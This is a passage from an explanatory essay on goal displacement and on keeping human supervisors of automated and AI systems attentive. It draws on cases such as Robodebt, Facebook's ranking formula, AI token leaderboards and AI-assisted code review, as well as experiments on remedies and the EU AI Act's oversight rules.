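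Whether the scheme is a case of goal displacement depends partly on whose purpose we consider. Welfare law already required officials to pay people what they were entitled to and recover only what people owed. The departments that ran the scheme had worked under that duty for decades, so they arguably displaced it. But the scheme itself may never have had any goal except saving money. The Royal Commission's findings make this possibility hard to dismiss, because officials went ahead despite the legal advice and the cabinet proposal did not explain the legal problem.

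### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced it would change how it ranked posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said these interactions would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

The company needed something it could count, so it assigned points to interactions. According to the Wall Street Journal, which obtained internal documents in 2021, an early version of the formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. It then gave more weight to interactions between people who were close. Both a thoughtful reply to a friend's bad news and an angry reply in an argument about politics could score well.

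Researchers inside Facebook warned that the change was rewarding outrage, the Journal reported. European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more attacks on their opponents because those posts now reached more people. In 2020 Facebook dropped part of the formula for posts about politics and health, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it would noticeably reduce interactions.

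Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. It also said that people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, and that it had staff working on the problem. The point about divisions fairly answers anyone who blames the formula for political polarisation, but the formula could have failed to promote meaningful interaction without making society any more divided.

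If the announcement reflects Facebook's actual purpose, the case meets the test fairly well, because staff warned that the score was rewarding the wrong posts and the company protected the score. The main reason for doubt is that the Journal also found that employees were worried in 2017 about people commenting and posting less. Facebook depends on advertising and had an obvious interest in reversing that decline, so increasing interactions may have been the goal from the start, with well-being as the public explanation. Facebook could also have wanted both. Its partial correction in 2020 suggests that the stated purpose still mattered somewhat.

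### Counting how much employees use AI

Many employers want their staff to use AI, and some now measure their use. They often count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes and that AI companies use to set prices. Employees who use more tokens just to raise their count are said to be "tokenmaxxing".

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many AI tokens they used. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the workers had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user had used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, a price Fortune quotes for one of Anthropic's models, the top user's tokens would have cost about $1.4 million, though Meta may well pay less. Some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals.

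The leaderboard was soon taken down. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it voluntarily. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down* quotes a company message blaming leaked data, and neither explanation mentions wasted tokens.

The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, describes a more official programme at Amazon, which wanted more than 80 per cent of developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards. Amazon told employees that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but some believed that managers were watching them anyway, and colleagues were using AI agents to automate unnecessary tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amazon and Meta had both scrapped their tracking. A senior Amazon executive told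 staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

When hardly anyone has tried a new tool, a crude target such as a token count may get people started, and that may justify the waste. Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital makes roughly this argument in The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*. The investor Michael Burry replies there that much of the use comes from quotas and leaderboards and cannot last. Press reports don't show what share of the use was padding, so they can't settle the disagreement.

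*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on a record of every query that about 5,000 employees of a Chinese medical-device company sent to an internal AI assistant. The company had built the assistant to help them find technical documents, customer records and regulations. Only 14.8 per cent tried it in its first month, so the company required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short.

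The requirement got people to try the assistant. Another 31.2 per cent of employees used it for the first time in the following month. But 95 per cent of users sent no more than 220 queries a month, and queries surged as the monthly deadline approached. About 31 per cent of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

Three months later the company halved the target. Some branches applied the change at once, others waited, and 15 still enforced the old target at the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared the branches and estimated that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee a month. About 90 per cent of the reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent.

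Saved time can't easily explain the rise in sales. Even if each of the 26 or so useless queries had taken five minutes, dropping them would save just over two hours a month, or about 1.3 per cent of a 170-hour working month. Salespeople may have started using the assistant better, or they may have resented the quota. The branches that switched early weren't chosen at random, so something else about them could have raised sales, although their sales had followed a similar trend to those of other branches before the change. The evidence that the high target produced useless queries is much stronger than the evidence that the change raised sales.

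None of these companies clearly meets the condition of persistence. They wanted to get useful work out of AI, and people tried to raise the count instead, but the companies dropped or relaxed their measures within months. The medical-device company did so without understanding the problem. It lowered its target after employees complained that 200 queries took too long, but headquarters didn't look at what employees were asking the AI. The 15 branches that kept the old target don't show displacement either, since headquarters had announced the change in an informal memo and some managers were waiting for clearer instructions.

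### A target to double output

Token counts measure how much AI people use, but one mid-sized software company set a target for output. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code.

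*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compared developers with colleagues in the same months, was that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

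The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces, the response Goodhart's law would lead us to suspect. The number of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. Output rose when each developer started to use AI and kept rising with use, without the jump at the target's announcement that we might expect if people were gaming it. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

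These checks are evidence against the simplest kind of gaming, but they don't show how useful the extra code is. AI can write long-winded code, so more lines may not mean more progress. Some of the extra bug fixes may also repair faults that AI introduced, which He and colleagues could not rule out.

The larger change was in how people reviewed the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
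|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

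The company seems to have increased what it counted by giving up some code review, which it didn't count, but the study doesn't establish that this did harm. People review code mainly to catch defects and to learn from one another's work, and the company could sensibly review less if AI caught the same defects. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not especially likely to need a quick fix. Although these signs are coarse and would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain in three years, they give no evidence that the purpose of review has suffered. The study also doesn't report that the company's leaders continued despite a warning.

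### Were the supervisors inattentive?

Complacent supervisors stop checking, but in most of these cases the people in charge regularly checked a figure, and the problem was what it left out.

| Case | Figure the organisation followed | What the figure left out |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Hamlet ratings | Private schools and businesses, and perhaps people's loyalties |
| Veterans Affairs | Days until an appointment | Veterans whom nobody had booked |
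| Robodebt | Debts and savings | Whether people owed the money |
| Facebook | Points for interactions | Whether the interactions were friendly or hostile |
| Medical-device company | Queries per month | What employees were asking |
| Software company | Merged pull requests | How carefully anyone had reviewed them |

The Phoenix managers are the clearest example of people paying close attention to the wrong target. They displayed each clinic's results on posters and updated score sheets with weekly data. One senior doctor noticed from the figures that two colleagues seemed to have appointments free within a day or two, although both had long backlogs. He concluded that they were probably keeping slots empty and asked a manager to raise it with them discreetly. But the figure left out some veterans, and monitoring it more carefully would not have helped them.

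Facebook's managers were also attentive, since they had their own researchers' warnings. It is harder to say whether the officials behind Robodebt were. Before the scheme, staff would often ask employers for pay records when the figures didn't match. The government deliberately removed much of that work and left welfare recipients to find their old payslips. The checks could disappear without any official growing careless, and by 2017 the remaining problem was that officials would not act on what they had learned.

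Inattention is easier to find in the other cases. Some advisers in Vietnam had more hamlets than they could visit, and the headquarters above them rarely used the ratings. The medical-device company recorded every query but did not read the queries before it changed the target. The software company's reviewers most resemble the people in the complacency experiments, because they approved more and more machine-written work with fewer comments, but we can't tell whether they had come to trust the code too much or had run out of time.

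The software company's case suggests that losing sight of a machine's purpose may lead people to become complacent about it. The company's leaders set a target for output, the volume of code grew faster than the number of people available to review it, and people checked it less thoroughly as a result. None of the cases shows the reverse, with people first becoming complacent about a machine and then losing sight of its purpose.

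## What keeps supervisors checking, and can the law require it?

The reviewers at the software company approved more and more AI-written code without comment. Telling them to be careful would probably not have helped much, since adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's simulator. Remedies that change what supervisors experience, or what they are held accountable for, have worked better. But most of the experiments were small and lasted a few hours, and hardly any involved AI agents. European law will require human oversight of many AI systems from December 2027, but a company could probably comply and still have supervisors who miss most errors.

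### Seeing the machine fail

People who have seen a machine make a mistake tend to check it more carefully than people who have only heard that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found this in a 2008 study of 24 people running a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, and they later checked it more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

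In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used the same simulation to test how long such a lesson lasts. Their 88 engineering students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four instrument readings. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

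| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, about 20 per cent of students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 per cent of those who had. The difference is only seven people, so the true reduction could plausibly be between about 3 and 29 percentage points.

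The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Even as their trust returned, they kept checking more than the other students, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed over the session, compared with 92 per cent. It seems that people can learn to trust a machine again and still keep checking it, at least for two hours. The experiment did not test whether they would still do so months later.

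Opening the readings did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. An employer who only counted checks would have concluded that all five students had checked properly.

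The lesson may also be limited to the kind of failure people have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey divided 24 people into two groups. During training, one group used an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, while the other was only told that failures might occur. Experiencing the failures made people better at noticing missed alarms, but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. This makes it harder to train people to supervise AI agents, which can fail in many more ways than a fault detector. A programmer who has caught an agent leaving out refunds may check refunds carefully next time and overlook a mistake in the dates.

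This kind of training takes time and needs a place where the machine can fail safely. Trainers must also avoid overdoing it, because someone who has seen dozens of staged failures may waste time checking a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

### Giving the task back for a while

Another remedy is to switch the automation off now and then so that people do the work themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the automated engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants kept the automation on throughout.

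All the groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for 10 minutes caught significantly more failures afterwards than the others. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often people would need to take over during a working week. It also doesn't show why manual control helped. Participants may have got back into the habit of looking at the gauges, or handling malfunctions may have reminded them that things go wrong.

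The output lost to manual work depends on how much faster the machine is. Suppose it does a job four times as fast as a person, and the person does the job by hand for a tenth of the time. Total output falls from 4 units an hour to 3.7, or by 7.5 per cent. That may be acceptable in an office, particularly if the manual work also preserves skills. In a cockpit or an operating theatre, the person may be out of practice, so the employer would have to choose a quiet moment or use a simulator.

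### Knowing when to be suspicious

Supervisors could also check less often but more selectively if they knew which outputs were doubtful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its current judgement.

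The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The study tested experienced professionals in a realistic simulator, which makes the result more persuasive than most in this field.

The earlier calculation shows why this information is valuable. There, the machine erred once in a thousand cases, and each check cost 1 unit but saved only 0.4 on average. Suppose the machine marks 50 of those thousand outputs as doubtful, and the one error is among them. The error rate in that group is 2 per cent, so checking each marked output saves 8 units on average.

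Having a machine flag its uncertain outputs fails when it reports high confidence in a wrong one, because people will check the flagged outputs and miss the error. People also have to notice the warning. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty indicated that its positions were unreliable, but only with two small abbreviations, and nobody acted on them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can't rely on advice they haven't seen yet, so *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of delaying it. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

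All three obstacles are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. Taken together, they reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The obstacles were also less helpful for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, even though those people may need more help.

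In a later study, however, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to record provisional findings from X-rays before seeing an AI's. The radiologists then agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first seems to have made them more attached to their own answers but no better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

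Deciding first can make decisions worse if the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 cases, and deciding first leads people to reject an extra 10 per cent of its wrong answers and an extra 5 per cent of its right ones. If they replace those wrong answers with right ones and those right answers with wrong ones, they avoid 1 mistake and make 4.5 new ones. An employer should therefore measure both kinds of rejection before adopting the remedy.

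There is some evidence that the opposite approach, giving people answers straight away, has a lasting harmful effect. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

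Before asking an agent to write a program, a programmer could write down what a few of the results should be, though writing the whole program by hand would defeat the purpose. If she had already noted that a $40 payment and a full refund should total zero, she would have found the fault in the agent's billing code more easily.

### Planting errors

Airport security staff have to look for weapons in X-ray images that almost never contain one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into some of the images. Staff learn at once when a weapon they reported was fictional, and they also learn when they have missed one. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends the same method for people who oversee automated decisions. Its report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),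 gives no figure for the benefit.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Planting weapons for screeners to find makes targets less rare, so screeners may miss fewer real ones. Later work by Wolfe's group suggests that people who expect more targets mostly become more willing to report one, so screeners are also likely to stop more harmless bags.

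Planted errors also let an employer measure how well people are checking, which is hard to do with real errors because nobody knows how many were missed. Suppose a company plants 50 errors in the work a reviewer checks over several months, and she catches 20, or 40 per cent. If she also catches 12 real errors in that time, there were probably about 30, and she missed about 18. With only 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower.

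This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. In the experiment with hidden defects, participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another, so a company could make the same reviewer look good or bad by choosing which errors to plant.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic did something similar with its testers, but only to measure their vigilance. An employer who adopts the proposal shouldn't react to every miss, because even an alert reviewer might miss one planted error in five.

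Planting a fault in a program or a prescription is also riskier than projecting a weapon onto a suitcase's X-ray image, because the fault can do harm if the reviewer misses it. The system therefore has to remove it before anyone uses the result.

### Answering for the right thing

An employer might expect people to check more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Their 181 participants worked on simulated flight tasks with an imperfect aid, much as in the 1999 experiment. The researchers made four groups answerable for different things:

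- their overall performance
- the accuracy of their decisions
- the speed of their responses
- how well they steered

Four groups of participants were held accountable for either overall performance, accuracy, speed or steering, and a fifth group was not held accountable for anything. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than the fifth group. Those accountable for speed or steering did no better than the fifth group.

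All four groups knew that someone would hold them to account, so feeling watched can't explain the difference. Accountability seems to have directed people's effort towards whatever they had to justify. Checking a gauge takes time and attention, and someone accountable for speed or steering has good reason to use them elsewhere. The software company had told its engineers to double their output, so its reviewers were in much the same position as the participants accountable for speed.

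Other results are mixed. Accountability made no significant difference to the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because they already felt responsible for their flying. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but only if they weren't held accountable.

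Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy afterwards shared more with the agent and took more time. An employer who wants careful checking probably has to accept some delay.

It also matters who demands the explanation. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people try harder and decide better, but that they can decide worse when they try to anticipate someone else's preferences. If a claims officer has to justify her decisions to a manager who dislikes large payments, she may check refusals less carefully than approvals.

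The EDPS describes related field experiments from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involving 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

### Proposals for AI agents and what they would cost

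Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help people oversee AI agents, most of them borrowed from research on other systems. They call for experiments to test such measures on agents.

| Proposal | How it could work | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows the programmer all its changes together | An early step may already have done harm |
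| Reasoning probes | Before approving a risky step, she states what assumption her approval rests on | She may type anything to get past the question |
| Rotation | She alternates between supervising agents and programming without them | The company loses some of the time it hoped to save |
| Role separation | Someone who gains nothing from the program's approval reviews it | The reviewer may know less about the program |
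| Monitoring review times | Software notes when her reviews get shorter but she approves just as often | Her employer may use the record against her |

Users dislike being slowed down, which is a serious obstacle because they often choose the tool or its settings. Many Claude Code users had already switched off some of its permission prompts. A developer whose product makes people stop and think could lose them to a competitor with fewer interruptions. An employer can insist on these pauses, but people in a hurry may find ways around them.

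Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that the measures are subject to Goodhart's law. Reviewers who know that short reviews count against them can leave a page open without reading it, and they can reject work over trivial details if rejections count in their favour.

Review times can also mislead an employer when nobody is cheating. In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary, but kept opening more than 90 per cent of those needed to verify the diagnosis. The students had learned to check more efficiently, yet software that looked for a decline in checking might have flagged them as careless.

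Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, because a reviewer has to find the errors to score well, but people may learn what the planted ones look like and search for little else. An employer could reduce the temptation to do this by using the scores only to improve training, not to set pay, but reviewers would then have less reason to worry about a low score. It isn't clear how the same test could provide both accurate scores and a strong incentive to check carefully.

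### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, welfare and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
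- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or overrule its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

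Awareness is one of the weaker remedies for automation bias. Teaching students about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training or instructions could not prevent it. Practice with a failing machine has reduced errors since then, so that conclusion is too pessimistic if "training" includes such practice. But a provider could try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual, and the wording doesn't require more.

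Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The two reviewers can work in sequence, or judge the case at the same time without seeing each other's answers.

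A second reviewer helps much less when the error is hard for everyone to catch. In the experiment with hidden defects, 3 of 12 participants failed to fix the refund fault and 11 of 12 failed to fix the timetable fault. At those rates, two people reviewing each program independently would both miss the refund fault about 6 per cent of the time and the timetable fault about 84 per cent. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but the pairs shared a screen, whereas the Act requires people to confirm a match separately.

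### Should the law rely on human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. An agency can answer any complaint about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

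IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the second fault. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch bad recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Air France flight 447, where public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

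In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with automation complacency. The company could have reviewed recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

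The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It argues that an organisation should not treat oversight as a substitute for a reliable system, or the overseer as a scapegoat. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), it sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. It also says employers should allow enough time for review, train people on examples of failure, and have outsiders audit the arrangement.

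Polish job centres failed to meet some of these conditions between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules gave advisers the authority to change the category, but advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

These criticisms don't show that the law should drop the requirement, because even poor oversight can catch some errors. Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and its testers refused 13.6 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, using both would reduce the share missed to about 9.5 per cent. This small gain could be worthwhile if the commands might destroy a company's records.

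Removing human checks can also do great harm. When Australia's government introduced Robodebt, it cut much of the human checking of pay records, and hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. A legal duty to keep competent people in the process, with time to look at the evidence, might have made those checks harder to remove.

Article 14 also partly answers Elish's objection, because it puts duties on the provider as well as the operator. If the operator has no usable way to stop a system, the provider has broken the rule, whatever the operator did. Without this duty, a company could leave out the stop control and still blame the operator.

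Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by Johann Laux, who wants organisations to assume that overseers can be mistaken or biased. The organisations would publish how their oversight performs in tests, rotate the people responsible for it and let those affected go to court.

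Regulators could already ask a welfare office how many planted errors its reviewers catch, how long they have for each case and what happens to those who overrule the system. The errors would need to be realistic and an independent auditor would need to run the test, or the office could raise its catch rate without improving its reviews. If reviewers caught only a tenth of serious errors, the office could no longer count their approval as a main safeguard. It would have to improve the review, make the system more reliable or stop using it for those decisions.

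## How can a workflow keep its purpose explicit?

An office whose reviewers catch every planted error can still treat people badly. Suppose the invented insurer's policy requires customers to report water damage "promptly", but the office's procedure is to refuse any claim that arrives after 14 days. A careful reviewer catches every departure from the procedure, so when a colleague pays a late claim from a woman who was in hospital for three weeks, the reviewer reverses a correct decision. If the reviewer were less careful, more customers would get what they are owed under the policy.

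Attention helps only if the reviewer checks against the right standard, which may not be written down. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls this problem in programming the "intent gap" between what people ask for in ordinary language and what a program does. He argues that software can help people assess a specification, but only the user can ultimately say whether it is correct.

Engineers, soldiers and managers have developed several ways to write down a purpose and keep it in use. Few have much experimental evidence to support them, and all can become mere paperwork.

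### Recording the reason for each decision

In *Intent specifications* (2000), Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of complex systems, proposed a new format for software specifications that links each design decision to the reason for it. An ordinary specification describes what a system does and how, so an engineer who reads that an alarm waits 10 seconds can't tell whether the delay prevents false alarms or was chosen arbitrarily.

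The full version has seven levels, which cover the management of the project, the system's goals, the principles behind its design, the behaviour of its components, their detailed design, the finished code or hardware, and the system's operation. Each level describes the whole system from a different angle. An engineer can follow the links upwards to find out why a feature exists, or downwards to find out how the system meets a goal.

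For example, the specification for TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions, requires the system to protect aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. It also records the assumption behind that figure, that an airliner flies at up to 600 knots. If faster airliners came into service, engineers could find the requirement that depended on the old speed and trace the parts of the design it affected.

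A record like this might have helped the Royal Majesty. If the autopilot's designers had written beside the position alarm what they expected a GPS receiver to send when it had no satellite signal, the installer could have checked whether the ship's receiver sent that.

The evidence for intent specifications comes mostly from demonstrations. In *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist applied the method to the software of a NASA robot that serviced the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Such work shows that engineers can write intent specifications for real systems, but not that they make fewer mistakes with them than with ordinary specifications.

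The weakness of recording the reasons for a design is that they have to be kept up to date. The engineer who changes the design has to do this work, but the benefit goes to whoever maintains the system years later. An outdated reason can be worse than none, because the maintainer may believe it.

### Showing operators what the plant is for

Leveson's levels build on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people find faults in technical systems. His abstraction hierarchy describes a system at five levels, each of which serves the one above. An invented plant that supplies a town with hot water might look like this:

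| Level | In the hot-water plant |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Homes get enough hot water |
| Abstract function | The water and energy going in balance what comes out or stays in the tanks |
| Generalised function | Pumping, heating and storing |
| Physical function | What each pump, valve and boiler is doing |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like |

Control rooms often use "mimic" displays, which diagram the pipes and pumps with readings beside them. Ecological interface design adds the upper levels. If a pipe leaks, every reading on a mimic display may look plausible by itself. An ecological display would also show that more water is entering the system than the tanks and outlets can account for, so the operator can notice the problem even if nobody designed an alarm for that leak.

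Kim Vicente tested ecological interface design for his thesis, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, and found no earlier experiment that had compared an ecological interface with another kind. Several followed, including three by Ham and Yoon (2000) in *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks*, which used a simulation of a nuclear plant's secondary cooling system. People diagnosed faults and ran the process better when the display included information about functions.

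The most realistic test used a full-scope simulator and six crews of licensed operators from a nuclear power plant. *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, by Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, reports that ecological displays had a marked advantage over mimic displays when crews were monitoring for unanticipated events, but made no difference on other tasks. A companion analysis by Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that crews had better situation awareness with the ecological displays in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not in those where crews had procedures to follow.

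This pattern makes sense because if somebody foresaw the problem, the procedure already contains the answer, and operators have less need to reason from the plant's purpose. But six crews is a small sample, and Lau and Jamieson called evidence from industrial settings "in short supply" in *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor*.

The method is also harder to use where no physical law connects the parts to the purpose. A display can calculate whether water is being lost, but no similar calculation can show whether an insurer has paid a family what it owes them. A "customer value score" at the top of the claims office's screens would only be another proxy.

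### Stating the end so that people can leave the plan

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is meant to achieve. The US Army added it to its doctrine in 1982, drawing on a German tradition of giving subordinates a mission and trusting them to decide how to carry it out. If the plan fails, subordinates can abandon it and still pursue the operation's purpose.

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, examined how a commander communicates this purpose. An exercise with four US Army battalions suggests that doing so is difficult. Each battalion commander wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and his four company commanders used those orders to make their plans. The company commanders then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the enemy had blocked their mission, though they could still serve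 the battalion's wider aim. In the other, they had completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next.

The battalion commanders described what they would want in each case, then judged their subordinates' answers. They accepted 17 of the 32 answers as matching their intent. But three of those matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation, and another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described. Excluding those six leaves 11 answers, or 34 per cent of the 32.

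Company commanders who succeeded referred to the statement of intent, while those who failed generally did not. Officers who had served longer under the same commander did not clearly do better. Every company had a statement, so the exercise can't show how much worse they would have done without one.

Some statements are also poor. The statements in one collection of 97 ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander was proud of a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do, which left his subordinates little to fall back on if those tasks became impossible. When a puzzled officer asked him to clarify, he gave a much more useful answer, which was that if the officer's battalion failed at one particular task, another unit would be unable to get through.

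Letting people depart from the plan also makes it harder to coordinate them. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a destination and a deadline and left the rest to them. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The ferry company would face a milder version of this problem if it told gatekeepers that the timetable exists to get islanders to work and hospital. A gatekeeper could then hold the boat for a late bus, but he would also need to know that some passengers have a train to catch.

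Any office could adapt the exercise as a simple test. A manager describes two or three situations that the procedure doesn't cover, writes down what she would want done, and compares her answers with her staff's. A later field study of 166 soldiers in 49 teams reported that training of this kind improved their shared interpretation of intent after two hours. The study measured agreement, however, so it doesn't show whether the soldiers interpreted the intent correctly.

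### Tying evidence to a claim

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw the argument as a diagram. The main claim goes at the top, the smaller claims that together support it go below, and the evidence for each goes below those. The diagram also records assumptions and the conditions under which the claim should hold.

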